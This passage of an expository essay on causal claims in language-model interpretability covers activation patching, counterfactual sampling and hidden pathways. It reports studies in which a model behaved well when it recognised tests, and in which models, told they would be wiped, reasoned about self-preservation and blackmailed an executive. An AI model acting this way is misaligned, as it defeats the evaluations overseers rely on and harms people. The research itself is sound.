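Lin and Liu checked ten well-known papers, including the study by Wang and colleagues, for stated identification assumptions. None had a section on them, though six discussed some of them in part. Five treated a validation metric as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three more partly did so. Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers with two human coders, and again found no dedicated section. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 substituted validation for identification, depending on how they resolved disagreements. On the stricter count, 2 of the 7 activation patching papers did this, compared with all 6 papers on sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting activations into features.

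These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear to be. Lin and Liu picked the ten papers by hand, and a single person coded them, so this sample can't be used to estimate how common the practice is. The coders of the larger audit saw only each paper's abstract and basic details such as title and venue. An abstract would rarely reveal whether the main text has a section on assumptions, so the coders, who found no such section in 30 papers, would have found few or none even if many of the papers had one. Agreement between the coders, corrected for chance, was 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether it substituted validation for identification. Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement on disclosure supports their case, because clear statements would have been easy to code, but it could equally mean that the coding rules were vague.

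Their proposal doesn't rest on the counts, however. It asks authors who use causal language to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or reports an association.
2. Name the identification strategy behind any causal claim in the abstract.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons for believing each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a description of the evidence that would count against it.
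5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions turned out to be false.

For the indirect object study, this would mean stating that the circuit contains all the routes by which GPT-2 small does the task, that patching does not activate parallel circuits, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Lin and Liu would have Wang and colleagues test the first two assumptions. They also complain that Wang and colleagues never engaged with later evidence about parallel pathways. That complaint is unfair because the paper came out before the evidence did, but later researchers would have known exactly what to check if the paper had stated the assumption.

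Lin and Liu anticipate that such sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to distinguish real tests from perfunctory ones. A numbered list of assumptions would let a reader see which conclusions depend on, say, pathway exclusivity, and which hold without it because they concern only the measured effect.

### The pragmatic reply

Some researchers doubt that interpretability needs guarantees of this kind. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems chosen so that success would be evidence of progress towards a real goal. In the team's view, the field's practical successes came from a useful but highly incomplete understanding of models.

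Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers subtracted a steering vector, a direction in activation space that they associated with awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. This result was useful even without proof that the vector was the unique representation of test awareness, because it showed that the perfect score was no reason for confidence.

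How well that defence holds up depends on how people use the 8 per cent figure. "With this vector subtracted, the model misbehaved in about 8 per cent of tests" is a claim about an intervention, and the experiment supports it. "The model would have misbehaved in 8 per cent of these tests if it had not recognised them" is a counterfactual about a concept, and the experiment supports it only if subtracting the vector removed recognition and did little else. The figure could be too high if the vector also carried some of the model's caution, or too low if some recognition remained. Nanda and colleagues describe the fix as partial, which supports treating the figure as a warning more than as an estimate.

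Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it depends on something that also holds outside the task. They point to edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and to classifiers built on sparse autoencoders that fail on new kinds of data. Nanda and colleagues cite the same weakness in those classifiers but draw a different lesson. They had predicted that the classifiers would generalise better than ordinary ones, and found by testing, without any theory of identification, that they mostly didn't. Such a theory might have predicted the failure earlier, but Joshi and colleagues concede that using it this way remains future work.

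In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues set a more demanding practical standard, judging interpretability by the decisions and interventions it makes possible. They ask that a method beat simple baselines such as prompting, work across different settings, and have targeted effects without damaging other abilities. A patch can meet that standard even if its explanation remains uncertain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely shares this pragmatism but adds that a test of usefulness still needs a control, because the same procedure might produce equally impressive results on a meaningless alternative. For the steering experiment, the control could be to subtract random vectors of the same size and check whether misbehaviour rises just as much.

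## What "would have done" can mean

The claim "Without this component the model would not have lied" leaves open why the component is missing. A researcher might have overwritten its activation halfway through the run, the prompt might have been a different one on which the component stays inactive, or the developers might have trained a model that never had the component. The claim can be true in one of these cases and false in another, and part of the dispute about patching comes from people having different cases in mind.

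The small network used earlier to show that patching can be exact computes h = 2x, b = x and y = ReLU(h − 1) + b, so an input of 1 gives h = 2 and y = 2. The question of what y would have been without h has a different answer in each case.

| Reading | What happens to h | What else changes | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | a researcher sets it to 0 on input 1 | nothing, so b is still 1 | 1 |
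| Backtracking | the input is one that naturally gives h = 0 | the input must be 0, so b is 0 too | 0 |
| Retraining | the network never had it | the remaining weights adapt during training | 2 |

The output after retraining without h depends on the training data. Suppose every training input was above 0.5, where the original network's output equals 3x − 1. A network without h can learn the same outputs by computing y = 3b − 1, which gives 2 on input 1. "Without h, the output would have been lower" is therefore true if someone overwrites h or changes the input, but false if someone trains the network without h.

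### Backtracking

In a deterministic system, an event could have gone differently only if a law had failed or the starting conditions had been different. Pearl's interventions correspond to the first case, since they keep the outside variables as they were and break one equation. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* develops the second case for structural causal models. Every equation still holds, and the hypothetical change is explained by different values of the outside variables, with a preference for values close to the actual ones.

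Backtracking often has more than one answer. In the paper's example above, an outside factor sets X, Y is X plus a second outside factor, and Z is X + Y plus a third. The actual values are X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, and overwriting Y with 3 makes Z equal 3. If Y had reached 3 naturally, Z would depend on where the extra 1 came from. Z would be 3 if it came from Y's own outside factor, 4 if it came from a larger X, and 3.5 if half came from each. To choose between these answers, we have to say which starting conditions count as closest to the real ones. For a language model, many prompts might give an attention head the same output and still lead to different answers, or there may be no prompt that gives that output. In the small network, no input produces h = 0 together with b = 1, although overwriting does.

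Backtracking is also poor at distinguishing causes from things that merely occur alongside them. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock breaks it. If the closest situation in which Billy doesn't throw is one in which neither of them throws, the bottle would have survived without Billy's throw, so his throw counts as a cause. By the same test, a component could count as a cause of a model's lying merely because it is active whenever the model lies.

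Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, applied backtracking inside small networks. To suppress a group of neurons, Bleher changed the input until the unaltered network gave them lower activations, then checked which other neurons had changed. In a hand-built network that sorts points by quadrant, this linked early neurons that detect the sign of a coordinate with later neurons that detect the quadrant. The links ran in both directions because changing the input affects both early and later neurons, whereas overwriting a later neuron can't affect an earlier one. The method therefore shows which neurons change together more than which ones drive the others.

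People use both readings in ordinary speech. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* reviews experiments in which participants tended to backtrack when asked what would have caused a hypothetical event, but mostly didn't when asked about its effects. So two careful readers could interpret the same sentence about a model differently.

### Which reading a claim needs

Researchers answer the overwriting question with every form of patching or ablation, whether they insert a zero, an average or a value from another prompt. They can answer the backtracking question for one alternative prompt by running the corrupted prompt without a patch. Most patching experiments include that run as a baseline, so researchers often have both answers and report only one. The two answers are the same when the patch replaces a whole layer at every position, as in the Eiffel Tower example.

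Patching can't show what a model would have done if it had been trained without a particular head. Ablating the head on every prompt removes it from a finished network whose other weights developed alongside it. Finding out requires training a model without the head, and probably several, since training runs also differ by chance.

The right reading of a safety claim depends on how the claim will be used. An engineer who plans to suppress a component in a deployed model needs the overwriting answer for many prompts, while a developer who wonders whether a different design would have prevented the lying needs the retraining answer. Claims that mention beliefs or intentions usually call for backtracking. Someone who says that a model would have misbehaved if it had not recognised a test is worried about real use, where nothing in the prompt suggests a test. The experiment that subtracted a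 test-awareness vector was a form of overwriting, so it is good evidence about real use only to the extent that the altered state resembles the model's state on prompts that don't suggest a test.

This distinction doesn't undermine the argument that patching gives exact counterfactuals, because that argument is about overwriting activations. The model might behave differently in a natural situation. That possibility doesn't make the patching result wrong, but it means the result doesn't establish what the model would do in that situation.

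### Would it have said "no"?

The earlier example of a model that sometimes lies showed that even the overwriting question can lack a definite answer when a model samples its words. A similar case shows how much the possible answers can differ. Suppose a model answers a question with "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4, and a patch changes these probabilities to 0.3 and 0.7. If the model said "yes" in one run without the patch, would it have said "no" in that run with the patch?

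Suppose 60 of 100 runs give "yes" without the patch, and 30 of the same 100 would have given "yes" with it. These totals don't determine which runs' answers the patch would have changed.

| How the runs pair up | "yes" both times | "yes", then "no" with the patch | "no", then "yes" with the patch | "no" both times | Chance that a "yes" would have been "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much overlap as possible | 30 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 30/60 = 0.5 |
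| Independent | 18 | 42 | 12 | 28 | 42/60 = 0.7 |
| No overlap | 0 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60/60 = 1 |

If a is the probability of "yes" both times, the answer is (0.6 − a)/0.6. Since a can be anything from 0 to 0.3, the answer can be anything from 0.5 to 1. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2021) describes counterfactuals in general as pairings of this kind, called couplings. It compares the two distributions to two piles of sand. Knowing the shape of both piles doesn't tell us where each grain of the first pile ended up in the second.

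Running the patched model afresh pairs the runs independently and gives 0.7. The Gumbel-max construction, which Ravfogel and colleagues use, reuses the same Gumbel noise in both runs and gives 0.5. With only two options, the model outputs "yes" when the noise for "yes" exceeds the noise for "no" by a large enough margin, and the patch raises that margin. Every run that produces "yes" with the patch also produces "yes" without it, which is the largest possible overlap.

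### Replaying the randomness

A computer usually generates random numbers by a fixed rule from a starting value called a seed, so someone who has saved the seed can reproduce the draw and determine exactly what the model would have said with the patch. In the lying example, the probability of "yes" was 0.6 without the patch and 0.3 with it. The sampler here outputs "yes" if its random number is below that probability. If the number was 0.45, the model said "yes" without the patch and would have said "no" with it. If the number was 0.2, it would have said "yes" both times.

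That answer holds for one sampling program, however, and the choice of program can be arbitrary. Suppose the model has a third option, "maybe". Without the patch, the probabilities are 0.6 for "yes", 0.3 for "no" and 0.1 for "maybe". With the patch, they are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A common sampler lays the options end to end on a line from 0 to 1, in vocabulary order, and picks the one where the random number lands. If the order is "maybe", "no", "yes", half of the runs that said "yes" would have said "no" with the patch. If the order is "maybe", "yes", "no", none of them would have.

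Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, concludes from this sort of dependence that counterfactuals should leave out the particular random numbers used in sampling. If a program takes its seed from the clock, a run on Wednesday would have used different random numbers from the run on Tuesday, but people who ask what a model would have said aren't asking about the day it ran. Beckers proposes treating the sampling as truly random, so that we can find out what the model might have said to a different prompt by running it on that prompt. Beckers develops this only for changed prompts, but the same reasoning applied to a patch gives 0.7.

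One of Beckers's own examples shows an odd consequence of the proposal. Suppose a system picks one of 1,000 outputs with equal probability, and a change to its input would not alter those probabilities. If it picked output 1, Beckers's account gives only a one in 1,000 chance that it would still have picked output 1 after the change, whereas shared Gumbel noise makes this certain. Anyone who thinks an irrelevant change would not have affected the outcome will prefer shared noise.

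Neither account is wrong. Beckers's account describes what the model tends to do, and the saved-seed account describes what one run would have produced. The fall from 0.6 to 0.3 is more informative than either for judging whether a patch makes a model safer, because a different random number could have reversed the outcome of any single run.

### Generating counterfactual text

In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) built a sampler that stores the state of the random number generator at every token and replays it after a change to the text. They point out that reusing the seed alone isn't enough, because if the model's input has a different number of tokens, each random number ends up at the wrong position.

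They chose Gumbel noise for its counterfactual stability, which means that a different token can replace the original only if its probability has grown by a larger factor than the original's. For example, if a model picked "A" when the probabilities were 0.6 for "A" and 0.4 for "B", and a change raises "A" to 0.7, the replay picks "A" again. To test the method, they took answers to 2,000 questions, replaced one random token in each, and let the model rewrite everything after it. On both models they tried, the new text stayed closer to the original with the stored noise than with fresh noise. The line-based sampler also kept the text closer than fresh noise did, but not as close as Gumbel noise did.

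In one test, Ravfogel and colleagues, who infer the noise instead of storing it, edited the weights of GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome. They generated counterfactual versions of 75 sentences in which the original model had put the museum in Paris. Rome appeared in 54.6 per cent of these versions, and 45.4 per cent still had Paris. Fresh samples from the edited model should contain "Paris" less often than that, because the noise was inferred from sentences in which the original model had chosen "Paris" and therefore favours that word.

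*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* objects to favouring the original token when its meaning can change. In its example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual is what the agent would have done if it had met a lion, but in that scene option 2 is to face the animal. Shared noise makes "2" more likely, so a cautious choice in the bear scene counts as evidence for a reckless one in the lion scene. The paper's method carries over the caution instead of the digit. A similar problem could arise in work on deception. If a patch changes what the model takes a question to mean, a repeated "yes" might be honest in one run and a lie in the other.

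Later work uses shared noise in practice. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) replays recorded noise to generate alternative versions of student writing, and *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) uses the same construction to work out what an automated controller would have done if the user had asked for something else. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) gives competing models the same random numbers and needs up to 75 per cent fewer samples to reach the same conclusions on benchmarks. Patching experiments could benefit in the same way, even when researchers care only about averages, because shared noise removes some of the chance variation between the patched and unpatched runs.

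### When one word changes the rest

Changing one token in a long text can alter much of what follows. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write a story about a Captain Lyra who finds a treasure, watches it vanish and ends up alone. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest with the same sampling noise. The new version matched the original for a while, then diverged and ended with Maeve kissing her lost love at sunset. Changing the word "sea" to "blue" also produced a happy ending.

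When the random numbers used in sampling are saved and reused, the claim "if the captain had been called Maeve, the story would have ended happily" is exactly true of that run. But it is poor evidence of the name's effect, because random numbers first used to complete a sentence about treasure are now used to complete a sentence about something else. Researchers have to compare many continuations to find out whether a name or a step of reasoning matters.

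In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Their main test puts a model in charge of a company's email, where it learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the model at 5 pm. The researchers collected 20 reasoning texts that led to blackmail from each of four models. For every sentence, they cut the text just before it and had the model continue 100 times. They then compared the outcomes when the new sentence meant something different with those when the original sentence was present.

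Macar and colleagues measured the difference by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. At first all types of sentence seemed about equally important, but the measure was misleading because a model often brought a deleted idea back a few sentences later. They therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out, and counted only continuations in which it never returned. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts. Removing them barely changed the outcome, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003, while removing sentences that laid out a plan for blackmail changed it more.

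This is evidence that the self-preservation sentences did little to cause the blackmail. It doesn't show that the threat of being wiped had no effect, because the emails announcing it stayed in the prompt throughout. Macar and colleagues also caution that the written reasoning may not match what happens inside the model.

Macar and colleagues' method is a form of backtracking. The sampling noise is an outside variable, and the unaltered model would have written the resampled sentence if the noise had been different. Inserting a handwritten sentence is closer to overwriting. They compared the two by adding sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to hold back. Handwritten sentences, and sentences copied from other texts, had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects,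 and some types cut the rate by up to 100 per cent. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5 per cent of handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text right after them, compared with 11.4 per cent of resampled ones.

Part of the gap may come from how the sentences were selected. They were matched by similarity of meaning, and a doubt that arises naturally in a model's reasoning may also contain details of a new plan that a handwritten doubt lacks. Even so, a researcher who had tried only handwritten sentences would have concluded that expressing doubt hardly matters.

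Another of their experiments transfers text much as patching transfers activations. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and picked 40 reasoning texts that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then put the beginning of each text after the same question without the hint, and let the model finish it 100 times. The model chose the hinted answer more often as they transferred more of the text. The rate usually rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence, so most of these texts contain no single step without which the model would have answered differently.

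## Whether activations the model never produces can show how it works

Patching an activation can put a model in a state it would never reach on its own, as can inserting a human-written sentence into its reasoning. The patched run shows what the model does in that state, which may differ from how it normally works.

The small network used earlier shows how this can mislead. It computes h = 2x, b = x and y = ReLU(h − 1) + b, and setting h to 0 on input 1 lowers its output from 2 to 1. Suppose another network has one extra term:

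y = ReLU(h − 1) + b + 2 × ReLU(b − h)

On every natural input (0 or more), b is never larger than h, so the extra term is zero and both networks give the same output. But if a researcher sets h to 0 on input 1, the extra term becomes 2, and the output of the network with that term rises from 2 to 3. The same patch lowers the other network's output.

Both results show exactly what each network would do if h were overwritten. In the second network, though, the result comes from a hidden pathway, a route that is inactive on natural inputs but that an intervention can switch on. The patch switched it on by creating an off-distribution activation, an internal state or combination of states that the model doesn't produce on natural inputs.

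Researchers can't solve this by allowing only states that occur naturally. In both networks h is always twice b, so natural runs can't show how much of the output comes through each. To separate the effects of two quantities that always vary together, researchers have to change one without the other, which creates a state the network never reaches by itself. The result is evidence about normal operation only if the rest of the network handles that state with the computations it normally uses.

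### Natural values in unnatural combinations

Patching usually inserts values that the model computed on a real prompt. This doesn't guarantee a natural state, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show with a simple geometric example. Suppose a network's activations for one class of inputs have two coordinates and fill a disc of radius r. One input gives the point at the right-hand edge, and another gives the point at the top. If a researcher copies the horizontal coordinate of the right-hand point into the top one, the new point is r to the right of the centre and r above it. Its distance from the centre is

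√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r

The patched point is well outside the disc, even though the network has produced each of its coordinates separately. Mixing points closer to the centre can give a point inside the disc. If each coordinate were r/2 instead, the patched point would be about 0.71r from the centre.

Grant and colleagues prove that patching is certain to stay inside a region only if every value of each coordinate can occur with every value of the others. Among regions without dents or holes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet that condition. For any other such region, some patch will land outside, but the proof doesn't establish how often.

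The two coordinates could also stand for the outputs of two attention heads. Copying a head's whole output from another prompt gives an output the model does produce, but it may never occur together with the other heads' outputs. Replacing an entire layer at every position avoids this problem but makes it impossible to separate the effects of the layer's components.

To see how far interventions move activations in practice, Grant and colleagues examined three methods:

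- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations of two groups of prompts.
- Sparse autoencoder reconstruction replaces an activation with a version rebuilt from its features.
- Distributed alignment search, or DAS, uses training to find directions in activation space whose values can be swapped between prompts to produce the behaviour that a proposed algorithm predicts.

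They tested mean-difference patching and a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and DAS on a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model. They measured the earth mover's distance, the average distance the points in one cloud would have to travel to match another cloud. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was.

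Off-distribution activations are therefore common with these methods. The measurements are less informative about ordinary patching, because none of the three methods copies a whole component's activation from another prompt. Grant and colleagues caution that distance from the model's usual activations doesn't by itself make a method's conclusions wrong.

### Harmless and pernicious departures

An unnatural activation is harmless if what makes it unnatural has no effect on the rest of the network. Suppose the next step multiplies an activation h by a weight matrix W, and a patch adds a vector v for which Wv = 0. Then W(h + v) = Wh, so the patch changes nothing downstream. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of a value, changing it from 2 to 5 has no effect, even if 5 never occurs in that context.

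Grant and colleagues call a departure from the model's natural activations pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or causes a change in behaviour that appears only in other contexts. In their worked example, three ReLU units feed a score, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural inputs. The patch adds the average difference between the classes to the class B activations.

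| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first example, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second example, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch makes the network classify both class B examples as class A. For the first example, the whole score comes from unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural inputs. For the second, the patch works through unit 1, which is also active on a natural class A input. Someone who looked only at the scores would count two successes and might conclude that the patch had found how the network recognises class A.

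A hidden pathway can also change behaviour in contexts that nobody tested. Grant and colleagues add a class C to the example, along with a context signal that raises C's score. The patched first example is still classified as A when the signal is 0.5, but as C when it is 0.9. Without the patch, the signal would have to exceed 1.25 for the answer to be C.

Whether this is a problem depends on the claim. Adding this vector does make the network answer A for both class B examples at the original setting. But it would be wrong to conclude from the first example that the network normally recognises class A this way, because no natural class A input uses unit 3.

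### Two directions that do nothing alone

A hidden pathway can make it seem that a direction in activation space carries information that the model doesn't use there. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input to its output. It has three hidden values:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

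The value h₁ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call h₂ dormant because it can affect the output but never varies. Only h₃ carries information from the input to the output. Suppose a researcher runs the network on input 0 and patches in values from input 1.

| What the researcher patches | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
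| h₁ | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| h₂ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| h₁ and h₂ together | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal between h₁ and h₂ | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 |
| h₃ | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

Patching along the diagonal changes the activation only in the direction (1, 1, 0). The two inputs differ by 1 in h₁ and by nothing in h₂. The patch splits that difference equally between h₁ and h₂, which moves h₂ from 0 to 0.5. Since h₂ has a weight of 2, the output moves from 0 to 1, as it would if the researcher had changed the input.

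Patching h₃ also creates an unnatural state, because h₁ and h₃ are equal on every natural input. This is harmless because h₁ doesn't affect the output. The diagonal patch, however, depends on a value of h₂ that never occurs naturally. Both patches produce the same output, so a researcher can't tell from the output alone which one used the network's normal pathway.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They used DAS to look for a direction that carries the positions of the names, including in the layer 8 MLP. This MLP lies between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Mover Heads but, according to Wang and colleagues, contributes little to the task. It maps 3,072 neuron activations to 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in which the neurons can vary have no effect on its output.

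Each patch's score is the percentage of the logit difference that it removed. A score of 0 per cent means that the patch did not change the logit difference on average, and a score above 100 per cent means that the patched model usually preferred the wrong name.

| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
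| That direction without its inactive part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The inactive part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, although replacing the whole activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name. Removing the part of the direction that can't influence the MLP's output also eliminated most of the effect. No part of the residual stream is strictly inactive, so the test there removed the part of the direction that the three Name Mover Heads don't use in their queries, and the direction kept most of its effect.

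The directions also worked on new names, objects and sentence templates, so DAS probably had not just memorised the training examples. An effective direction existed even after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers, so finding one is poor evidence that training gave the MLP a role in the task. The residual stream results show that DAS can also find a direction that the model does use.

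### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept the algebra but object to calling these effects illusions. They regard the effects as facts about how the network represents information, and they argue that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations.

Their example is h₃ in the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. They split the h₃ direction into a part that can't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). If the input is 1 and the source input is 5, patching h₃ gives an output of 5. Patching with the remainder alone gives 1.8, only 20 per cent of the way from 1 to 5, so h₃ fails the test.

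That result depends on whether the remainder is rescaled to length 1. Makelov and colleagues define patching with a direction of length 1, but the remainder is shorter. With rescaling, the patched output is 5 and h₃ passes. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the failure worse, but by their own formula it removes the failure. The diagonal direction also passes with rescaling and fails without it, so neither version of the test separates the good direction from the misleading one in this network. The example still supports the more modest conclusion that removing the inactive part isn't a reliable test on its own.

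Wu and colleagues' stronger argument is that activations naturally vary in many directions that later layers ignore, such as h₁ here. A direction that tracks a real feature will therefore often include an inactive part, so finding such a part doesn't prove that the direction is spurious.

Wu and colleagues also question how much the experiment on GPT-2 found. The direction in the MLP changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, compared with 74.8 per cent for the direction in the residual stream. They consider 4 per cent a failure to find any structure. They point out that the logit difference can halve without changing the model's answer, for example if its probability for the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025.

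Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection. Several components often contribute to one decision, so a component can matter without being able to reverse the decision alone. GPT-2 small also starts with a large logit difference in favor of the right name, so removing nearly half of it was a substantial change. Still, checking how often the answer flipped would have given a researcher good reason to doubt the direction.

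The criticism of Makelov and colleagues' experiment on factual recall is more damaging. They found directions in GPT-2 XL that changed an answer such as "Paris" to "Rome", but they trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may not work for any other facts. The experiment shows that a patch can change a model's answer without locating where the fact is stored, but it doesn't show that a properly trained and tested DAS direction would have the same problem.

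Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP could contain two real signals that normally cancel out, and that the patch could change only one of them. They think this is unlikely because it would have to happen in many layers and because they found similar directions with random weights. These are good reasons to doubt that the MLP helps GPT-2 small with this task, but they don't rule it out.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). Both sides agree on what the patched network does, but they disagree about whether an effect that requires an unusual internal state reveals part of the model's mechanism. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that patching the whole state leaves the dormant part unchanged, and concludes that the network does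 not itself produce the effect. It also reports such effects in unmodified models on natural tasks when researchers use learned directions.

### Planting hidden pathways

In an ordinary trained model, nobody knows in advance which successful patches used a hidden pathway, so a method for detecting those patches is hard to test. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoid this problem by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, which range from 124 million to 7 billion parameters.

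Each planted unit measures the activation along one direction in a later layer and turns on only if that value exceeds the highest value on any benchmark prompt by some margin. The units are therefore inactive in normal runs on those prompts, and the models' answers stay the same. If an intervention gives the intended answer, Liu and Chen switch the planted units off and check whether the answer flips. If it does, they count the result as a wrong-mechanism success.

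In one of the benchmark's two tasks, the model chooses a verb after a phrase like "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chooses "he" or "she" after a phrase like "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations. The large total makes it easier to compare detection methods, but many runs share prompts and models, and the pathways are artificial, so the benchmark doesn't show how often ordinary patches activate hidden pathways.

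#### Distance from natural activations

An obvious way to detect patches that succeed through the wrong mechanism is to measure how far the patched activations are from natural ones. Liu and Chen scored such measures by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success measures as farther from natural activations than a randomly chosen genuine success. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

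Liu and Chen tried the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance to a flat surface fitted through nearby ones. On the gender task, both measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, which is worse than chance. Neither exceeded 0.62 on either task. Misleading patches were often closer to natural activations than genuine patches were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change was enough to trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer by the normal route often took a larger one.

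Researchers therefore can't assume an ordinary patch is safe just because the inserted activation looks normal. The pattern depends on which pathways Liu and Chen planted and which interventions they tried, so the result doesn't mean that closer patches are generally worse.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a toolkit for reward models, the networks that score a language model's outputs during training. When a patch's activation is far from natural ones, the toolkit labels the patch pernicious if its effect is large and harmless if its effect is small. Nadaf calls this a partial mitigation. The toolkit's distance measure, which adjusts for how much activations normally vary in each direction, scored from 0.28 to 0.82 in Liu and Chen's tests. A label based on it could miss a hidden pathway close to natural activations or cast doubt on a genuine effect far from them.

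#### Checking what happens downstream

Liu and Chen's own test looks at later layers instead of the patched activation. It has three steps:

1. Record the normal range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts that lead to the same answer.
2. Repeat the patched run, but hold every one of those neurons within its normal range.
3. Measure how much of the logit difference disappears, and divide by the typical logit difference in natural runs.

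Suppose a patched run has a logit difference of 4, which falls to 1 when the neurons are held within their normal range, and a typical natural run has a logit difference of 3. The result is (4 − 1)/3 = 1, so activity outside the normal range contributed as much to the logit difference as a typical natural run has in total.

This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges. Liu and Chen describe these cases as sanity checks, because the test checks for that kind of activity. The benchmark defines the right answer by switching the planted units off, and for some of those units, holding them in range does almost the same thing.

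The harder case is a pathway spread over 128 neurons, each of which stays in its normal range while the combination is unnatural. On the three larger models, the test's score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. The reason is the same as in the disc example, where limiting each coordinate to its natural range doesn't move the point at distance r√2, because both coordinates are already within range.

Liu and Chen tried moving the later activations towards nearby natural combinations before limiting each neuron. This raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task, but on the gender task it reached only 0.48 for Qwen and 0.57 for GPT-2. Even if every neuron stays in its normal range after an ordinary patch, a researcher can't rule out a hidden pathway.

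#### Training can find the wrong route

DAS is particularly vulnerable because it trains directions to produce the desired answer, regardless of how they produce it. Liu and Chen ran it on the gender task in models with planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range. Those pathways supplied most of the logit difference in between 81 and 100 per cent of its successes.

On the verb task, where the natural signal is stronger, the share was at most 7 per cent in GPT-2 but 47 to 76 per cent in Qwen. Training therefore doesn't always lead to a hidden pathway, even when there is one. For a method like DAS, a high success rate is weak evidence about the model's usual mechanism unless other evidence rules out hidden pathways.

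These percentages don't apply to ordinary patching. Copying a head's output from another prompt doesn't involve training a direction to get the right answer, so it doesn't select for hidden pathways, but it might still activate one by accident. Choosing the most effective of many patches introduces some selection, though far less than training does.

#### Results in unmodified models

Liu and Chen then applied the downstream test to four models without planted pathways, adding the indirect object task for three of them. They counted a success as suspicious if holding later neurons in range removed more than a typical natural logit difference. They also ran a restricted form of DAS, which excludes both the direction that ordinary DAS found and the directions in which activations vary most.

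| Intervention | Where they tested it | Suspicious successes |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole residual stream at one position | All four models | 0.0% |
| Ordinary DAS | GPT-2 and both Pythia models | At most 0.8% |
| Restricted DAS, excluding one main direction of variation | Pythia-6.9B, three tasks | 0 of 2,232 |
| Restricted DAS, excluding one main direction of variation | Qwen2.5-7B, verb task | 49 of 154, or 32% |

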